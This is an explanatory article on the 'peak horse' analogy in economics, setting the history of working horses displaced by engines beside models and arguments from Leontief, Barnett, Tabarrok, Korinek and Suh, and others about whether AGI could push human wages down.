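# The peak horse analogy in debates about the economics of artificial general intelligence

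## What happened to working horses, and why economists compare people with them

The peak horse analogy is an argument about the future of human work. It compares people, who may one day compete with artificial general intelligence (AGI), with working horses, which had to compete with the internal combustion engine. AGI here means AI, with robots where needed, that can do every work task a person can do. "Peak horse" is the point at which the number of working horses stopped growing and began to fall. The human counterpart is a peak in the demand for labour, not in population, because owners bred horses for work and stopped when the work ran out, while employers don't decide how many people there are.

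The analogy is persuasive because horses had more work after a century and a half of new machines than before, and only then lost nearly all of it, in about forty years.

### Machines that made more work for horses

The golden age of English canals began around 1750. A horse can move roughly fifty times as much by towing a boat as by pulling a cart, so some observers expected canals to leave many horses idle. But cheaper transport increased the amount of goods being moved, and the country's demand for horses held steady or grew. Railways seemed a greater threat, and on some routes they were. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one did by 1833. But passengers and freight still needed horses to get to and from stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

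Railway companies became large owners of horses. The historian David Edgerton, in an extract reproduced in Solitary Way's *David Edgerton* (2008), writes that in 1924 Britain's largest railway, the London, Midland and Scottish, had about 10,000 locomotives and just as many horses, but little more than 1,000 motor vehicles. Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900. Their 2015 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, did much to bring the comparison into the debate about AI.

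People who feared the canals made what economists call the "lump of labour fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so that any work a machine does is taken from a worker. When a machine makes something cheaper, people usually buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and both create work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that someone in the early 1900s could have defended the horse's prospects in the same way, by accusing pessimists of a "lump of equine labor fallacy". The record up to then would have supported the optimist.

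### The engine as a general substitute

A general substitute is a technology that can replace a worker or an animal in all its roles. The internal combustion engine became one over decades, but the locomotive never did because it could not leave its rails. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) describe the steps in *Reshaping the Landscape*, an economic history of the American tractor. The petrol tractors of the 1900s were huge, and could plough and harrow but not work among growing crops. The small, agile Bull appeared in 1913, and Henry Ford's mass-produced Fordson followed in 1917. The Farmall of 1924 could cultivate between rows and send power directly to the implement it towed. Rubber tyres, which one maker introduced in 1932, made tractors suitable for hauling, until then a job for horses. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had them.

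Draft animals and tractors coexisted on American farms for a long time. In 1940, 53% of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had a tractor and no animals. Even so, tractors already supplied most of the pulling power on farms. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that their share was 11% in 1920, 40% in 1930, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960. They argue that the prices of horses and feed responded to the spread of tractors, which helps to explain why earlier studies found so little difference in cost between horses and tractors.

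### How many horses, and when

Published figures for the peak and the fall disagree, mostly because some include mules and some cover only farms, which leaves out town horses, the first to disappear. Olmstead and Rhode, who work from government statistics, are the best guide for the United States. The most quoted figures for England come from the economic historian Gregory Clark, in a passage that appears in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. The farm censuses in Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* give much lower numbers than Clark's because they leave out most horses in transport and industry.

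| What the figure counts | Highest figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules of all ages on US farms | 26.7 million (1918) | under 3 million (1960) | Olmstead and Rhode |
| Horses and mules aged three and over on US farms | 20.7 million (1923) | not given separately | Olmstead and Rhode |
| Horses off US farms | 3.45 million (1910) | 380,000 (1925) | Olmstead and Rhode |
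| Working horses in England, all uses | 3.25 million (1901) | under 2 million (1924) | Transport Geography, quoting Clark |
| Horses used for agriculture in Great Britain | 1.09 million (1901) | 0.78 million (1931) | Vision of Britain |

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked in 1918 and had fallen by nearly nine-tenths by 1960. Brynjolfsson and McAfee start from "more than 21 million" in 1900, before the peak; *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* puts the farm total above 24 million by 1910. The fall they report, "nearly 88 percent," is about right, but it fits a starting figure near 25 million better than the one they print. Another version gives 25 million horses in 1920 and a fall of 93%. The 25 million must include mules, and a 93% fall would leave fewer than two million animals, which is too few for 1960. A fall of 70% by 1950 is plausible. Olmstead and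 Rhode estimate that the pulling power of farm animals dropped 63% between 1920 and 1950, and 86% by 1960.

Timing depended on what the horses did. Finland's horse population peaked only in the 1950s, Edgerton writes, because loggers still needed them.

### Why a horse that works as well as ever can lose its place

The horse's strength did not change in these years, so the explanation has to lie in what its work was worth. In a competitive market, the wage is set by the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more unit of labour. Employers lose money if they pay more than the last worker adds, and lose the worker to a rival if they pay less. Horses draw no wages, but an owner similarly compares what one more horse brings in with what it costs to keep. That upkeep is the horse's equivalent of a subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive.

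A machine can push the value of a horse's work below the cost of keeping the horse. Suppose a tractor costs $12 a day to run and ploughs as much as eight horses. A horse's day of ploughing is then worth at most $12 ÷ 8 = $1.50 to a farmer, so a horse that costs $1 a day to keep is still worth keeping. If better engines cut the tractor's cost to $6 a day, the horse's work is worth at most 75 cents, and the farmer loses at least 25 cents a day by keeping it, even though it ploughs as much as before. Clark likewise writes that in England some wage would always have kept every horse in work, but that it was so low that it "did not pay for their feed".

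Feed was a serious expense. According to Olmstead and Rhode, a mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and draught animals on farms consumed the output of about 22% of all American cropland harvested between 1880 and 1920. The animals also took time to look after. American farmers spent 760 million fewer hours a year on their care in 1944 than around 1920.

### Leontief's fable and his forecast

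Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for his work on how industries depend on one another's output, was the first economist to give this history much attention. His comparison of workers with horses appeared in The New York Review of Books of 15 December 1966, though some writers date it to 1982 or 1983. He was reviewing a report by a national commission on automation, which held that displaced workers would find other jobs if government kept total spending high enough and the workers were willing to move. Leontief asked what a "National (Horse) Commission" would have reported in 1907. It would have found that employment was rising steadily, that the standard of living, measured in oats per head, was rising too, and that the working year was getting shorter (from 1,846 hours in 1890 to 1,638 in 1920). Extending these trends, it would have recommended more public spending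 to keep the growing number of horses in work, but no amount of spending would have saved their jobs.

Leontief returned to horses several times. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) used them to criticize a common statistic, output per worker. If you divide a constant harvest by a shrinking number of horses, the "productivity" of horses soars until the last one leaves the farm. This average doesn't show whether one more horse is worth having, so a rise in output per worker is poor evidence that workers are secure. Later authors most often quote his line that the role of horses "was first diminished and then eliminated". It comes from a chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. In that chapter he added that lower pay can only delay replacement,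 just as smaller rations of oats might have delayed the tractor, because machines keep improving while rations can shrink only so far.

In a 1982 *Scientific American* article, Leontief argued that computers were taking over mental work as engines had taken over muscular work. He saw a "chronic increase in unemployment" from one business cycle to the next. Conversable Economist's blog post *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that American unemployment was above 10% when the article appeared but later fell to 5.5% or lower in several separate periods. The post gives Leontief more credit for expecting unequal gains, since income inequality did grow. His later modelling also predicted a milder outcome than the horse fable. According to Schweitzer Online, his book with Faye Duchin concluded that, under certain conditions, automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000.

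So the forecast did not come true in the time Leontief gave it. That is evidence that he misjudged the computers of 1982, which were nowhere near a general substitute for people. It is weaker evidence against the comparison with horses, which concerns what happens once such a substitute exists.

### The argument as premises

The phrase "peak horse" came later. An early use in this debate is in *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a post by the economist Brad DeLong that Equitable Growth published on 24 September 2015 and that also asks what "peak human" would look like. DeLong was replying to the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth, who had written, without discussing horses, that most workers would still have useful tasks in a highly automated economy. He replaced "workers" with "horses" in their sentence and observed that someone could have written it just as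 confidently a century earlier.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A long record of surviving new technology proves little about the next technology.
2. A general substitute can arrive after many partial ones.
3. When a worker produces less than its upkeep costs, employers do not keep it on.
4. AGI would be a general substitute for people.

If all four conditions hold, AGI could do to human employment what the engine did to the horse's. The history of working horses is relevant to the first three, but as a single case it shows only that such a decline can happen. It isn't relevant to the fourth, which depends on what AI turns out to be able to do.

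DeLong gives a reason to take the first premise seriously for people. Until now, he argues, every machine that replaced human muscle or dexterity needed a human brain to guide it, and the demand for brains more than made up for the lost demand for muscle and dexterity. On this view, people stayed in demand because of a particular limit on what machines could do. Horses had also stayed in demand because of such a limit, the locomotive's need for rails, until machines could travel without them.

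### Unlimited wants and the two economic differences

Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept most of this reasoning, although they open their reply to Leontief by saying that humans "are not horses". They first argue that human wants create jobs only if people are needed to satisfy them. This answers an argument, dating back to the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, that there will always be work because human wants have no limit. Demand for transport has grown enormously since 1900 but has created almost no work for horses. If automated farms, factories and warehouses could supply whatever people wanted, consumption could keep rising while employment fell.

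They then give two economic reasons why people may fare better than horses: people have wants that only other people can satisfy, and people also have skills that machines lack. But they allow a "real possibility" that the two together will not create enough demand for labour in the long run. They add that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. They think Leontief overlooked such differences, though in 1966 he had already remarked that horses with stocks and bonds would have prospered.

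In their argument from skills, they wrote that machines would not do everything better than people for "at least the next decade". In 2015, no robot could sort a bowl of coins as well as an average child or clear a table as well as a restaurant busboy, and people still had better common sense and were better at planning towards goals and finding useful new ideas. That decade is now over, and people still have work.

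Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that the share of Americans of prime working age with a job was the highest on record apart from 2000. He saw at most a faint sign of weaker hiring among junior programmers. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, added that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated. About half of the value of computers and electronics still goes to labour when the whole supply chain is counted.

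Part of the explanation may be that a job is a bundle of tasks. Imas told Patel that if AI does nine tasks out of ten, the worker can concentrate on the tenth and get more done. If that makes the product cheaper and demand rises enough, the employer may even hire more people. Trammell cited a model by the economists Gans and Goldfarb in which a firm may choose not to automate even those nine tasks, because the machine does them less well than a person would. He thinks the same logic could later work against people, because once AI does most of a job better and faster, a human doing the last tenth would make the whole product worse.

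Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right about their decade, and AI is still only a partial substitute for human workers, as the tractor was for horses before 1924. But it is hard to infer from such gaps in a machine's abilities how long they will last, and the argument that people's skills protect them holds only while machines lack those skills.

### Wants that only people can satisfy

The argument that people value human company does not become outdated in the same way, because better machines do not directly weaken it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee call it the strongest reason to expect human work to last. Their examples are actors, athletes, bartenders, coaches, teachers and therapists, whose customers pay partly because a person does the work.

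Imas calls this the relational sector, meaning goods and services that buyers value more because a human took part. He thinks it could extend well beyond performers. A doctor's paperwork and even the diagnosis might be automated, while patients still paid extra for a person to deliver the news and offer support. In an experiment he described, people bid real money for an art print. When they heard that only one copy existed, they valued it much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When they heard that there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped sharply and the price of the AI-made one did not change. Imas interprets this as a desire for connection with a particular artist. If so, the premium for human work is real but shrinks when the product comes in bulk.

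He acknowledges that his relational argument works only if a human is "not a horse", meaning that replacing the person lowers the value of the result, and only if this is true of enough jobs. A horse was an input, and nobody who wanted a field ploughed cared what had pulled the plough. Nobody has the data to say whether enough jobs meet this condition. Researchers would have to measure, for each service, how much more people will pay to keep a human involved.

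Trammell's central prediction is that it will not be enough. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who foresees great advances in automation. Judging by the goods of the day, this economist might expect people to get their fill of yurts, yogurt and transport and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors kept coming up with new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

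The disagreement is about how fast people tire of automated goods. Total spending on these goods is price times quantity, so if doubling the quantity cuts what people will pay for each unit by more than half, spending shrinks and money is left over for human services. If the price falls by less than half, spending on automated goods keeps growing. Computing has so far fit the first case. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, yet, as Patel mentioned, the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. Lately there are signs of the second case, which is the pattern Trammell expects. Renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since, because AI had given people new uses for computing power.

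Horses also had a relational sector, in which people specifically wanted horses and an engine could not substitute. Leontief noted in 1966 that race tracks employed more horses than ever, but that this could not make up for the jobs lost on roads and farms. Olmstead and Rhode report that the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, more than in 1960, almost all of them kept for recreation. Although this demand had grown, it supported only about a fifth as many animals as had lived on farms in 1918.

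## Could wages fall below the cost of staying alive?

Horses lost their work when it became worth less than the cost of keeping them. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay published by Epoch AI in January 2025, Matthew Barnett argues that human wages could also fall below the cost of staying alive. He doesn't mention horses, but replies to the essay made the comparison.

### More workers for the same machines

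Barnett starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how an economy's output depends on its inputs:

Y = A · L^a · K^b

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital, meaning machines, buildings, roads and so on. The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. The wage is labour's marginal product, which here is the derivative of output with respect to L:

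wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b

Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative. More labour therefore lowers the wage, while more capital or better technology raises it. AGI has the same effect in this formula as a huge number of new workers.

If a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and AGI multiplies the labour supply by ten while capital stays fixed, output roughly quadruples but the wage is multiplied by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, a fall of about 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the two effects cancel and the wage doesn't change. Output then grows tenfold, in proportion to the inputs, which economists call constant returns to scale.

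In the short run, the wage depends on whether AGIs multiply faster than the capital they work with. Barnett finds it plausible that they would, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and a slow permitting process. But AGIs could also build infrastructure and do research. In the example, a 2.5-fold improvement in technology would make up for the missing capital. Barnett thinks wages may well hold up or rise for many years after AGI is in wide use.

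The argument counts AI as labour because a machine that needs no operator, and can also do any new job its arrival creates, competes with people in a way that earlier machines such as the power loom did not. Two centuries of new machines have raised wages, but those machines, as DeLong observed, still needed people to guide them. The argument therefore applies only to AI that meets the full definition of AGI.

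### Land, energy and the missing floor

Barnett's long-run case adds a fixed factor, an input such as land that investment cannot increase. If the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, then ten times the labour and capital multiplies the wage by 10^(−0.1), a fall of about 21%, unless technology improves by 26% to offset it. Output grows less than tenfold because the amount of land stays the same, which is a case of decreasing returns to scale in labour and capital.

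In these examples, a fixed supply of land lowers wages much less than a fixed supply of capital does. Wages fall by 90% when labour grows about 300-fold with capital fixed, but if only land is fixed, labour and capital must both grow ten-billion-fold to produce the same fall. Wages would fall faster if the exponent on land were larger, but modest technical progress could still more than offset the effect for a long time.

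Barnett answers that technical progress must eventually slow. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, more AGIs would lower wages, much as population growth held wages near subsistence before the Industrial Revolution. This argument is convincing about the very long run, but it is little help in predicting wages in any particular century, and Barnett doesn't calculate how soon progress would reach its limits.

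In the pre-industrial economy, wages had a floor at subsistence. When they fell below it, people starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AGI removes this floor because the labour supply no longer depends on people staying alive. The new floor is the cost of running an AGI, mainly its energy. Barnett expects an AGI to get more work out of a unit of energy than a person does, even on hardware no more efficient than biology, because people get tired, lose concentration and forget things. If AGIs multiplied until land was scarce, they could also push up the cost of growing food.

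He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He acknowledges that these are guesses. In making them, he took into account regulations that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and a period in which people don't trust AI with management and government.

Barnett separates wages from welfare. People could live well on dividends, government payments or charity even if their wages wouldn't feed them, provided they kept their property. In October 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil repeated the point in *Life after work*. They wrote that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, and would probably leave most people vastly better off. They compare humanity's future with the position of Qatar's citizens, who make up about 6% of the workforce and enjoy generous state benefits while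 migrants do most of the work. If American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, they calculate, the government could pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to achieve full automation as soon as possible, so its optimism also promotes the company's business. On wages, though, the essay is more pessimistic than Barnett was nine months earlier, when he thought wages were less likely than not to crash below subsistence within 20 years.

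### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Many economists answer such forecasts with the principle of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. Since this depends on trade-offs, even someone who is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth relied on this principle to predict that most workers would still have useful tasks.

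Horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton-mile is a ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Each acre ploughed means 5 fewer ton-miles hauled if a horse does the ploughing and 10 fewer if a tractor does, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

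Suppose a farmer has one horse, one tractor, three acres to plough every day, and customers who will pay for any haulage the farm can offer. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it has time left to haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul 30, so the horse's day of work is worth the extra 10 ton-miles.

Whether the farmer keeps the horse depends on the price of haulage. At 15 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in $1.50 a day, which is more than the $1 it costs to keep. If competition from lorries pushes the price down to 8 cents, the horse brings in only 80 cents a day and the farmer is better off without it, even though its comparative advantage in ploughing hasn't changed.

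Barnett likewise argues that comparative advantage is compatible with people earning any wage, including one too low to buy food. Dillon argues in *on comparative advantage and agi* that the principle identifies who should do which task to maximize total output, but does not determine what anyone earns.

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, argues that comparative advantage can still support good wages if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Suppose a certain amount of computing power could do $1,000 worth of medicine or $2,000 worth of engineering, and a human doctor could do $200 worth of medicine in the same time. As long as computing power is scarce, it makes sense to use it for engineering and leave medicine to the human doctor. There is some reason to expect scarcity, because the cost of building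 a chip factory has doubled about every four years, which suggests that energy isn't the only thing that makes computing power expensive.

Energy and land are different because people need them too. If they were the only limits on AI, its owners could outbid other people for them, and wages might no longer cover the necessities of life. Noah Smith, who set out to defend human jobs, therefore favours some legal limit on how much energy and land data centres can use.

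A large enough AI economy might not leave people any task that AI doesn't also do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, notes that when a very big country trades with a small one, the big country may keep making both goods, and its costs then set the prices. If AI is the big country, a person's work is worth at most the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. That could be a lot or a little, depending on the task and how scarce computing power is.

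### Tabarrok's case that people are not horses

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog *Maximum Progress*, defended comparative advantage in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), two weeks before Barnett's essay came out. He pointed out that less skilled workers' incomes have risen over centuries of competition with growing numbers of people who are better than they are at everything. Readers asked him about the horses, and he replied in February with *What About The Horses?* (2025), which instead attributes those higher incomes mostly to technology and capital. He has three reasons for thinking that people will do better than horses did.

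The first is that people and AI are not perfect substitutes. Two inputs are perfect substitutes only if they replace each other at the same fixed rate in every task. An AI that does the work of ten programmers would also have to do the work of exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without degrees are not perfect substitutes for each other. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for perfect substitutes. Tabarrok reports that it is just under 2 for more and less skilled workers, and he expects AI to differ from people much more than people differ from one another. When inputs differ in this way, more AI lets each person specialize and produce more. He argues that horses had nothing to specialize in because engines were about a hundred times better than them at everything.

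Engines weren't perfect substitutes for horses, which can graze, heal, breed and find their own way home. The tractor in the LessWrong example isn't worth a fixed number of horses either, because it is five times better than a horse at one job and ten times better at the other. But buyers will still stop buying horses if an engine is the cheaper way to do every job.

Critics also object that the gains from specializing depend on AI being scarce. Raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years, but starting another copy of an AI may take minutes. If copies are cheap, an extra person doesn't free an AI for better work, because the owner could have run another copy instead. The person's work has to be worth more than that of the AI the same resources would support. A human body uses about 100 watts, so if an AI could do the same work on 10 watts, the energy that sustains one person would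 run ten AIs. One commenter under Tabarrok's first post wrote that for this to happen, AI only needs to be easy to multiply and cheaper than keeping a person alive, not free.

Tabarrok concedes that people may produce more and still earn less if AI makes their products so abundant that prices fall faster than their output rises. He thinks this happened to horses once engines had made food and transport cheap.

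He therefore needs his second reason, that people can use new tools and horses can't. Food is cheap, but farmers still earn a good living because they can drive tractors. AI should produce many inventions that make human work more productive, and the higher returns it brings should attract investment in the equipment people use.

Horses benefited from better equipment, as the canals show, but they couldn't move on to operating the machine that replaced them. People have always been able to do that. A true AGI, however, could operate the next machine too, and investors would have to decide whether to equip a person or build another robot. New tools help wages only if equipping people remains a good use of the money.

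Tabarrok's third reason is that people will own the AIs, and he expects them to spend much of their new wealth on things that other people make. When one product becomes almost free, buyers tend to spend what they save on whatever is still expensive. Search engines made research far cheaper, he notes, and people spent the gains on restaurants and health care. When engines replaced horses, the money saved went mostly to goods that horses couldn't provide. People are more versatile, and he thinks they could move into whatever new work the spending creates, such as managing firms staffed by AI.

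Human versatility is less of an advantage against AGI, which by definition can do new jobs too. The remaining demand for human labour would come from people who specifically want a human, and the strength of that demand is uncertain. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* concludes that the labour share, the part of total income paid for work, will probably approach zero, although wages could still rise if total income grew fast enough. It also warns that a few star entertainers could keep the labour share up while typical wages fell as a share of the economy.

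Tabarrok lists two ways he could be wrong. Robots might advance quickly while AI stopped getting smarter, which would make machines closer substitutes for people without producing the inventions and wealth he expects. Or AI might create goods that everyone wants, that people can't make and that stay expensive, such as status symbols in virtual worlds. He considers both possible but unlikely. His three reasons show that wages need not fall just because AI is better at everything, but they are much weaker for AI that anyone can copy cheaply, the kind Barnett has in mind.

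### When more machines lower wages

In simple models, adding machines reliably lowers wages only when the machines are very close substitutes for people and there are also decreasing returns to scale, so cheap copies alone don't guarantee lower wages either. The table compares three model economies, each with one unit of human labour (L), as the number of machines (M) grows from 1 to 100.

| Machines and people | Returns to scale | Output | Wage with 1 machine | Wage with 100 machines |
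|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect substitutes | Constant | (√M + √L)² | 2 | 11 |
| Perfect substitutes | Constant | M + L | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect substitutes | Decreasing | √(M + L) | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The first economy has an elasticity of substitution of 2, close to the figure Tabarrok cites for human workers. Wages there rise more than fivefold, although labour's share of income falls from a half to an eleventh. In the second, adding machines leaves wages unchanged. Adding machines lowers wages only in the third, because machines and people crowd one another. If substitution is imperfect and returns are decreasing, wages can rise or fall.

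Contrary to a common intuition, under constant returns a person could still earn a decent wage even if a robot could do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. The kilowatt-hour would have become very valuable, making the owners of power stations rich, but the person's work would still produce as much as before.

Restrepo argues that wages hold up under constant returns. If some workers set up a zone without AGI and produced things as people did before, they could earn their old wages there, so in a competitive economy they wouldn't accept less outside it. This protects workers as a group, but some could still lose badly. The argument also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If the zone needs land or energy, it has to compete with the AGI economy for them, and the argument no longer holds. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI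 would help to expand the supply of both.

Tools can cause the same trouble as land. In the discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the post's author sketches an economy with two ways of making things, one with people and equipment and the other with robots alone:

Y = A_h · L^α · K_h^(1−α) + A_r · K_r

A_h is the technology that helps people, A_r is robot technology, and K_h and K_r are the capital invested in each. Investors move capital to wherever it earns more, so when robot technology improves faster, they stop buying equipment for people, which pushes wages down. If α is two-thirds, A_h has to grow at least a third as fast as A_r to keep wages from falling. If A_r grew by 10% a year and A_h by 2%, wages would fall by about 2% a year and halve in roughly 35 years.

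This economy has constant returns to scale, and its robots are not perfect substitutes for people, so the two conditions in the table aren't strictly necessary once capital has different uses. A shift in investment toward robots may be a more serious threat over the next few decades than a shortage of land, because it requires only that investors prefer robots. It also weakens Tabarrok's second reason, since new tools don't help people if nobody buys them.

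### Cheap hay and the cost of living

The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. That should have helped horses stay in work, but they were still replaced, so the value of their work must have fallen even faster than the cost of keeping them.

One explanation is that feed was only part of the cost of keeping a horse. A horse also needed a stable, a vet and a lot of human time, and tractors didn't make these cheaper. Noahpinion argues that urban land and human care were the resources that mattered, because people could use them more profitably for something else. Horses may also have become less useful in towns. One commenter on the LessWrong post points out that cities rebuilt their roads for cars and left nowhere to tie up a horse. An office staffed almost entirely by AIs might be similarly awkward for a human employee.

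People might fare better than horses, because AGI could cut the cost of almost everything. The post acknowledges that this weakens the analogy. If wages fell by 40% while prices halved, the real wage (what a day's pay can buy) would rise by a fifth.

But Barnett's formula measures the wage in goods, so it already accounts for a general fall in prices. The price of necessities relative to other goods could still matter. Suppose a person needs $40 a day to live, $20 for manufactured goods and services and $20 for land and energy, including what goes into food and housing. AGI cuts the first amount to $2, but competition from data centres doubles the second to $40. Staying alive now costs $42, so a person who earns $40 can't cover it, even though that wage buys more manufactured goods than before.

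For now, the energy a person needs is cheap. A body that uses 100 watts needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which would cost 36 cents as electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Food and housing cost far more, and much of the difference pays for land, labour and processing. AGI could make the labour and processing much cheaper. It could also make land more expensive, depending on how much land AI needs and whether governments let AI's owners outbid everyone else for it.

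## When wages would peak and how fast they would fall

The long growth in the number of working horses did not indicate that a fall would follow. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) describe an economy in which human wages follow a similar path, rising as machines take over more tasks, then collapsing before machines have taken over all of them. The paper doesn't mention horses, but its model can be used to work out when human wages would peak and how steeply they would fall.

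### How automation can raise wages and then lower them

The model divides all work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading students' expressions. Machines need more computing power for some tasks than for others, so the share of tasks they can do, Φ, grows as computing improves. People can do every task, and where machines can do it too, one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour.

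The tasks also depend on one another. Perfect slides are little use without a lecture, so a shortage of one task limits the value of the rest. The model represents this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, below 1.

As long as labour is scarce, people do only the tasks that machines can't. Capital K spreads over the share Φ, labour L spreads over the share 1 − Φ, and output is:

Y = A · [Φ · (K/Φ)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ) · (L/(1−Φ))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

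The wage is again labour's marginal product, and automating one more task has two opposing effects on it. Plentiful capital replaces scarce labour in that task, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. But the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks, so an extra worker adds less. The first effect is larger at low levels of automation and the second at high levels, so wages rise and then fall as more tasks are automated.

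Labour stops being scarce when Φ reaches K/(K+L), the point at which each human task gets as much labour as each automated task gets capital. Beyond that point, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

Korinek and Suh give an example with ten units of capital, one unit of labour and an elasticity of 0.2. With A = 1, the formula gives these figures:

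| Tasks machines can do | Capital per automated task | Labour per human task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 70% | 14.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 82% | 12.2 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 88% | 11.4 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% (10/11) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 9% |

The wage grows almost sevenfold while machines take over the first 82% of tasks. It then falls by about 85%, back to roughly where it started, as the machines' share of tasks rises to 91%, even though output grows by another third.

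The size of the fall depends heavily on the assumed values. In another of their examples, where capital and labour are equal and the elasticity is 0.5, the wage peaks at only about 1.46 and then falls by less than a third.

### The race between automation and investment

These examples hold capital fixed. In practice automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and the extra capital can make labour scarce again. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

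Korinek and Suh start their model with 61% of tasks automated and about two-thirds of income going to labour. Long-run wages depend on how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If it shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year. Faster automation raises wage growth up to a rate of 9%, at which wages and output both grow by 18% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly than output, so the labour share falls towards zero. (Korinek and Suh write that it approaches one, which contradicts the growth rates they derive.) Above 18%, wages fall to what a unit of capital earns and stay there.

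The 18% threshold is capital's long-run growth rate under these settings, and no rich economy has sustained growth close to that. If capital could grow by only 5% a year, wages would stagnate once the share of human-only tasks shrank by more than 5% a year. The 18% threshold therefore rests on an assumption that is favorable to workers.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. They take the AGI dates from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who in May 2023 expected AGI within 5 to 20 years.

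| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year, never complete | Grow by about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
| AGI in 20 years | Complete after 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | Complete after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Very fast at first, with a long tail of tasks left to people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

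In both AGI scenarios, the economy ends up growing by 18% a year, but wages fall. With the paper's settings, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, or roughly 64%.

In the burst scenario, wages recover because investment catches up with automation while some tasks still require people. Working horses never had such a recovery. If machines eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save.

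### Scarce minerals, faster research and reserved jobs

Barnett considers land as a fixed factor, while Korinek and Suh consider minerals that earn 10% of income. With minerals fixed, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. The shortage of minerals limits how much capital is worth building, so automation at any speed eventually outpaces capital accumulation. In their settings, the wage ends at 0.14, compared with 0.5 in the AGI scenarios.

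That result leaves out all technical progress except automation. In a separate version of the model, AI also speeds up research, and wages can rise rapidly again even after they have fallen to the return on capital. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to matter but don't combine them, so the ten-year peak is best read as a warning that fixed factors can hold wages down rather than a forecast of when wages will start to fall.

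Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep labour scarce. These jobs may not last, though, because it would be hard to defend human judges if AI judges were demonstrably fairer, and a robot priest might pass for a human one.

A government could also slow automation. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would do nothing until year 14 and then hold automation back. Wages would keep growing exponentially, but the country would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had.

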